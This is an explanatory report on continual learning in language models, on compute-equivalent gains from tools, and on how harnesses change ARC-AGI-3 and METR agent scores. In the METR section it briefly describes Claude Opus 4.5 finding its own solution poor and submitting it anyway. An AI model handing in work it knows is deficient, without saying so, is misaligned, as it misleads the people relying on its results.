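W stays fixed while training adjusts two narrow matrices, B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B and A together contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. A developer could store one adapter for each document or user, load it when needed and delete it on request.

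O'Neill and colleagues trained a new adapter for each of 20 facts, merging each one into the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model before training the next. After the last fact, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first 19 when trained on repeated sentences, and 46% when trained on varied examples.

In another experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more, varying how they presented each. The table shows how many questions about the first fact the model still answered correctly.

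| Training on the ten later facts | Original fact taught by repetition | Original fact taught with varied examples |
|---|---:|---:|
| Repetition | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| Varied examples | 47.8% | 44.2% |

How well the model retained a fact therefore depended almost entirely on how it learned later facts. This may be because repetition changed the weights more, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting.

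Even with varied examples, the twenty updates lowered the model's score on 100 unrelated questions, mostly mathematics and general knowledge, from 81.0% to 62.3%. The model also used facts better when they were in the prompt. After the updates, it correctly answered 73.9% of questions that required applying a new fact given in the prompt, but only about 46% of questions that required applying a new fact stored in its weights. The two sets of facts were different, but the gap is large.

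Separate adapters for each user would keep one user's facts from interfering with another's, but facts about the same user could still interfere with each other. In one test, O'Neill and colleagues kept all the earlier adapters active instead of merging them, and the model did no better. Training the adapters not to overlap didn't clearly help either. The harness could load only the adapter relevant to the current question, but it would have to find that adapter first, which brings back the retrieval step.

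### Is the old knowledge really gone?

A model that fails to answer a question may still hold some of the information. O'Neill and colleagues looked at facts the model had learned by repetition but could no longer use in any answer. Learning such a fact had raised the log-probability of the original sentence, and typically 69% of that increase remained. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact learned later. The newer facts seem to have interfered with the old ones without erasing them.

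Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, found something similar in small models that learned a series of classification tasks. They froze each finished network and retrained only its output layer. For methods that already used replay or similar protection, this closed 96 to 99% of the gap to a model that had learned all the tasks together. For plain training on one task after another, it closed about three quarters. Much of the loss was therefore in the link between the network's internal states and its answers. This helps explain forgetting, but a deployed model still gives wrong answers until someone retrains it.

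### Do deployed models learn from individual users?

Lin and colleagues, several of whom work at Meta, wrote in October 2025 that language models are "typically static after deployment", and Tandon and colleagues say the same of most AI systems. These are general remarks, not companies' statements about their products, so they don't show whether any widely used chatbot updates its weights for individual users. The memory features from Anthropic and Google described earlier keep files or summaries, which doesn't require changing the weights.

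A company could also train its next model on conversations with many users. Tandon and colleagues distinguish this from personal learning, because even a chatbot updated every hour would be the same for everyone at any given moment.

### Is continual learning the main missing ability?

Demis Hassabis listed continual learning among the breakthroughs that are likely still missing, and Steve Newman expected long-term memory to need changes to the network's architecture and training. One argument for this view is that much of what an experienced employee knows isn't written down, such as which colleague to ask, what a customer probably means and which parts of a program tend to break. The employee may not realise they know some of this until it becomes relevant, so a model in the same job might not identify what to put in its notes.

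The opposing argument is that long contexts and good notes could be enough for most paid work. Context windows are about ten times as large as in 2023, and a million tokens is already more than a person can keep in mind without notes. If windows grow to 10 or 100 million tokens and models get better at deciding what to record, a model might match an experienced employee without any change to its weights.

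In experiments so far, putting single facts in the prompt has worked better than training them into the weights. But facts are the easiest kind of knowledge to write down, so these results are little evidence about skills. A larger context window may not be enough, since Long and colleagues found that models answered fewer questions correctly as a user's history grew. A more direct test would be to give two copies of a model the same months of work, let one keep notes, train the other on its experience, and compare them on new tasks.

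To become good at chess or an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, a model currently needs reinforcement learning on many tasks, with a reliable way to score its attempts. Human developers set up this training today. A model that could create the tasks, write the scoring program and run the training itself might acquire such skills after deployment without better notes or a new learning algorithm.

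## How much of the gain comes from the software around the model?

Tools, search procedures and memory improve scores on different tests, and a ten-point gain in mathematics is hard to compare with a ten-point gain in answering factual questions. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training computation to get the same improvement without the addition.

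### Measuring additions in training computation

If a calculator raises a model's test score from 60% to 70%, and the model would need five times as much training computation to reach 70% without it, the calculator's compute-equivalent gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues estimated such gains from published results and ran no experiments themselves. They looked for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it, so most of their figures are lower bounds.

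| Addition | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Toolformer's tools | Facts, mathematics and dates | more than 20 | about the same |
| Toolformer's tools | Translation | 1 (no gain) | about the same |
| Chain of thought | School mathematics | about 9 | up to 10 times |
| LATS, a tree search | Programming | more than 10 | about 80 times |
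| A trained verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | School mathematics | more than 26 | about 200 times |

In a summary with the same title, Epoch AI estimated that the gains were equivalent to training with 5 to 20 times the computation, for less than 1% of the training cost. That cost covers only the preparation, and a search or a verifier also makes every answer more expensive. This matters much more in a product with millions of users than in a demonstration.

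The estimate covers models from 2020 to 2023, and it was rough even then. The gain depends heavily on the test, as Toolformer's results show. In another case, researchers trained a Google model further on carefully prepared scientific papers and took the most common of many answers. The formula Davidson and colleagues used gives a gain of 6 on school mathematics and 1.2 million on competition mathematics. They consider some of these figures implausibly high. A huge gain can simply mean that extra training barely improves the score on that test.

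It is also unclear how gains combine. Two additions that each give a gain of a factor of 5 would give 25 together if their effects multiplied, but only 5 if both corrected the same mistakes. DeepMind's AlphaCode combined six techniques for writing and choosing programs, which together gave a gain of a factor of about 6. The last one lowered the share of problems solved from 12.4% to 12.2%. Eli and Joel, who extended the analysis for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, had to rely on an ill-defined "average task". They concluded that only experiments could show how well additions combine.

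The compute-equivalent gain also doesn't separate software from training. Fine-tuning Toolformer to use its tools changed its weights too. A cleaner experiment runs one model, with fixed weights, in different harnesses.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from March 2026, has become the main test of this kind. Each game shows a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. Later levels combine rules the player could discover in earlier ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that ten members of the public tried each game, and that the foundation kept only those that at least two of them finished.

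A level's score depends on how many actions the player needs. If h is the number that a typical successful human tester needed and a is the model's number, the score is

S = min((h / a)², 1.15)

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25% on the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, so a model that matches the human on the first three and then gets stuck earns 6 of the 15 points, or 40%.

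Only moves in the game count as actions, not reasoning or tool calls, so a model with a code interpreter can write a copy of the game, try thousands of moves in it and play only the best ones. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) points out that comparing actions can reveal differences that don't show up in success rates, but that a model with human-like efficiency hasn't necessarily learned the same concepts as a person.

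The foundation published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and another 55 for a competition. The public games are easier, and harness designers can study them, so the official leaderboard uses only the semi-private set. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.5%.

Early trials showed that a harness could greatly change a model's score. On a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% in a harness from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The model could evidently read the grid and choose sensible moves, but a harness that worked for one game could be useless for another. The foundation therefore decided to give models no tools or special harness in its official tests.

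### When a model loses its reasoning

Even a plain harness determines what the model sees before each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored only 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

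When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol thought for less time before each action because it no longer had to work out the game again. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

Sol could have tripled its score without solving three times as many levels, because the formula squares efficiency. A model that solved the same levels with 41% fewer actions would nearly triple its score. But Sol did get further in at least one game, where it finished all six levels, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first.

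The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The comparison favours Sol because Opus 5's official score comes from the harder semi-private games. The article also reports a reply from François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize. He accepted general settings that any customer can use and that weren't developed for this test, but not harnesses made to solve it. He acknowledged that comparisons may be uneven because companies offer different settings, but found this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs.

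### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games with two software setups. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model has to write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features for keeping the hidden reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost for each level of reasoning effort.

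| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

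The Provider Adapter added 36 percentage points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort, so the harness's contribution varies even for one model on one test. Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness, but with the Provider Adapter the scores differed by little more than the value of one or two games. Extra reasoning seems to have partly made up for lost memory. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra did much better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

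The bottom row also suggests that retained reasoning explains only part of the gain. The model in that row was set to do no reasoning, so it should have had little or no hidden reasoning to keep, yet its score still rose by more than 60 points. Most of that rise probably came from keeping more of the conversation itself, including earlier boards and moves.

The Standard harness may also put Astra at a particular disadvantage. According to OpenAI, its models are trained to reason privately before they act and can still use that reasoning in later turns, and its products work the same way. Such training does little to teach a model to copy its conclusions into visible notes. This could explain why Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning. Without private reasoning, it may have put more of its thinking into the text that the harness kept. This is a guess,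 since ARC Prize doesn't offer an explanation.

The 37-point gap between the two best scores therefore combines the benefit of a good memory with the drop in performance from removing a memory the model was trained to use. Bai and colleagues saw the second effect when they removed the interpreter from a model trained with one. To separate the two effects, someone would have to train a copy of Astra to rely on visible notes and test it in the Standard harness.

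The Standard harness is the fairer way to compare companies' models. The Provider Adapter is closer to what customers use, and arguably to the human test as well, since people remember what they were thinking one move ago. Scores from the two setups are not comparable. TNW admits that its coverage compared Astra's 99.9%, from the Provider Adapter, with Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness.

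The model's share of the gain from 7.8% to 99.9% depends on which change is counted first, because the new model and the new harness reinforce each other. Replacing Sol with Astra in the Standard harness adds 55 points, and switching to the Provider Adapter then adds 37, so the model accounts for 60% of the gain. Nobody has published Sol's semi-private score with the Provider Adapter, but if the adapter tripled it, as it did on the public games, the score would be about 23%. Changing the harness first would then add only 15 points, and changing the model would add 77, or 84% of the total.

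### Solvers that the models write for themselves

Neither of ARC Prize's harnesses includes a code interpreter. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of providing one together with a complete record of the game. They started with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, which already let a model run programs and save files. (This Codex is a harness, not the older model that PAL used.) They then added a log in which the software automatically records every action, the model's plan and the resulting board.

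The log raised three models' scores on the public games by 15.7 to 21.0 percentage points. GPT-5.5's score rose from 24.0% to 41.2%. The researchers also removed tools to see which ones mattered.

| What GPT-5.5 could use | Score |
|---|---:|
| All tools, no log | 24.0% |
| Log, with file reading only | 23.1% |
| Log, with reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Log, with reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
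| Log, with all tools | 41.2% |

A complete log was therefore of little use until the model could search and analyse it with code, because a single log can exceed 320,000 lines, far too many to read. The model can write a Python program that replays every recorded action and checks whether the model's theory of the game predicts the recorded boards.

The log also made a large context window less important. As the researchers shrank the window before compaction from 244,000 tokens to 64,000, the score dropped steadily without the log but didn't fall with it.

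The log's benefit varied by game. In two games where the board shows nearly everything a player needs, GPT-5.5 did well with or without it. In another, where the player moves two blocks through a maze at once, the model scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. The model wrote its own simulation of that game and searched for routes, some more than 50 actions long. A conventional planner does the same kind of search, but here the model wrote both the description of the game and the search program.

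The result was similar in NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent. A model played five games in a row in the same dungeon and was scored by how often human players who got equally far went on to win. The log made only a modest difference in the first game. By the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had an average best score of 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in this harness. For a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find paths, then programs for combat and for moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with the actual game. For other games, it wrote tools that read the board, tracked the game's state and planned moves. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad.

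Even in the Standard harness, without code, Astra kept unusually precise notes. It invented a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. The model itself therefore did part of what a note-taking procedure in the harness would have done.

A small model can work this way too. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes The Duck, the Tufa Labs entry that won a competition round that ended in June. The Duck uses an open Qwen model with 27 billion weights. The harness turns the game into Python variables, and the model writes code, takes an action, looks at the result and continues. Old messages drop out of the context. The entries in second and third place used a different model, which chose actions directly instead of writing programs. Because the models differed, the result doesn't show that Python made the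 difference, and Tufa Labs credits better base models and the use of images.

Some companies report nearly perfect scores with code tools. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5, which wrote 734 scripts over 25 games. Strands Agents has published its code but offers no independent check of the score. It contrasts the result with Opus 5's official 30.16%, but there are 25 public games, so it is comparing a score on an easier set with one on a harder set. The harness also builds on PRO-LONG, which researchers designed partly for this test, so the result is weak evidence for the company's point that an ordinary production harness is enough. In NVIDIA's harness, Opus 5 interacts with the game directly instead of first writing a model of it, and TNW reports that it cleared every level. If both claims are right, the public games no longer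 distinguish between good harnesses.

### Why a more elaborate harness may add nothing

Programmers spend much of their effort refining harnesses. In February 2026, METR tested whether the best-known products beat a simpler harness on the tasks it uses to measure time horizons. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a basic loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, where one instance of the model gives advice, several propose actions and others rate them.

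METR then bootstrapped its results, repeatedly drawing random samples from them and counting how often each harness came out ahead. Two evenly matched harnesses would each win about 50% of the samples. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7%, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. METR thinks that a version of GPT-5 trained specifically for Codex might have done better, but doubts that the time horizon would have more than doubled. Claude Code and Codex are also designed for a user who checks in from time to time, and METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex still often ended a run by offering further help. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

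This finding is compatible with the large gains on ARC-AGI-3, because METR compared complete harnesses, all of which let a model use tools and see what happened. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness withheld tools and much of the model's memory. Fox and colleagues made both kinds of comparison. Adding the log gave GPT-5.5 about 17 points. WorldModeler, a specialised harness with a prompt of about 600 lines and two kinds of helper instance, scored 45.1%. That was only four points more than PRO-LONG, which has a prompt of about 30 lines, and WorldModeler used 5.8 times as many billed tokens.

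Other studies disagree about the size of the effect. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a leaderboard for software tasks where one model's score varied by nearly 48 percentage points between harnesses. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites Claw-SWE-Bench, a coding test where the choice of harness shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model shifted them by 29.4. But *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fitted a statistical model to results from many benchmarks and found that the range of effects was 5.2 times as large for models as for harnesses.

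Part of the disagreement comes from which models and harnesses the researchers included, because one very weak model or badly connected harness can greatly widen the range between the best and worst scores. A harness that fails to pass on a model's answer scores zero, just as if the model had no answer. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that one harness in the Claw-SWE-Bench study scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one. That 54-point difference is twice the range between the harnesses, and it has nothing to do with planning or memory.

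The best harness for one model may be a poor choice for another. *What Does a Harness Buy?* found real effects in particular pairings of model and harness, but no harness was consistently ahead. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models on the same benchmark. A company that sees a three-point gain from a new harness should therefore test the harness again when it changes models.

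### Do better models take over the work of the harness?

One view is that harnesses are temporary, because better models learn to do the same things without them. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the most general ideas in outside researchers' harnesses will move into the AI companies' own harnesses and finally into the models. It gives the example of chain of thought, which began as a way of prompting ordinary models before OpenAI trained it into o1.

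Several results fit this view. Fan and colleagues found that a written plan raised the success rate of only the weakest coding model, and conventional planners barely improved Gemini 3 Flash's results on PlanBench. The Duck's team found that hand-made tools hurt their model and that letting it improvise worked better. The third-placed entry in the same round had one component to propose several actions and another to choose between them, but its best run used neither. Official ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months without any code tools.

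Other results don't fit the absorption view. The log in PRO-LONG helped Claude Fable 5 about as much as it helped GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, although Fable 5 was far stronger overall. Astra, the strongest model in these tests, still gained 36 points or more from better memory. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, had mixed results. On one measure of success, stronger models varied less between harnesses (a correlation of −0.73), as the absorption view predicts. On another, there was hardly any relation (+0.16). The first result is only modest evidence, because there were just ten models and the strong ones were closer to the maximum score, which left them less room to vary.

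Separating two kinds of work helps explain the results. Some parts of a harness make decisions for the model, such as when to plan, which of several ideas to try or what to write in a note. A model can learn to make these decisions itself, and a fixed procedure may then hinder it. Other parts store text, run programs and carry out actions. Training can teach a model to use a log well, but the model still needs software to keep the log and to run code for exact results.

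Retained reasoning and compaction belong mostly to the second kind. They have moved from separate harnesses into OpenAI's API, where a developer only has to turn them on. They are still software, though customers may mistake them for part of the model, and the same weights do worse without them.

Scores in a plain harness can also rise for a narrower reason than absorption, such as training on tasks similar to the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games, though there is no evidence that it did. ARC Prize credits stronger logical reasoning for the gain. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules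 of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

ARC Prize now plans to publish scores from both of its harnesses, but harder games are needed to test fairly whether the gap between them closes as models improve. Astra already scores nearly 100% with the Provider Adapter, so any later model that does better in the Standard harness will narrow the gap, whatever the reason for its improvement.
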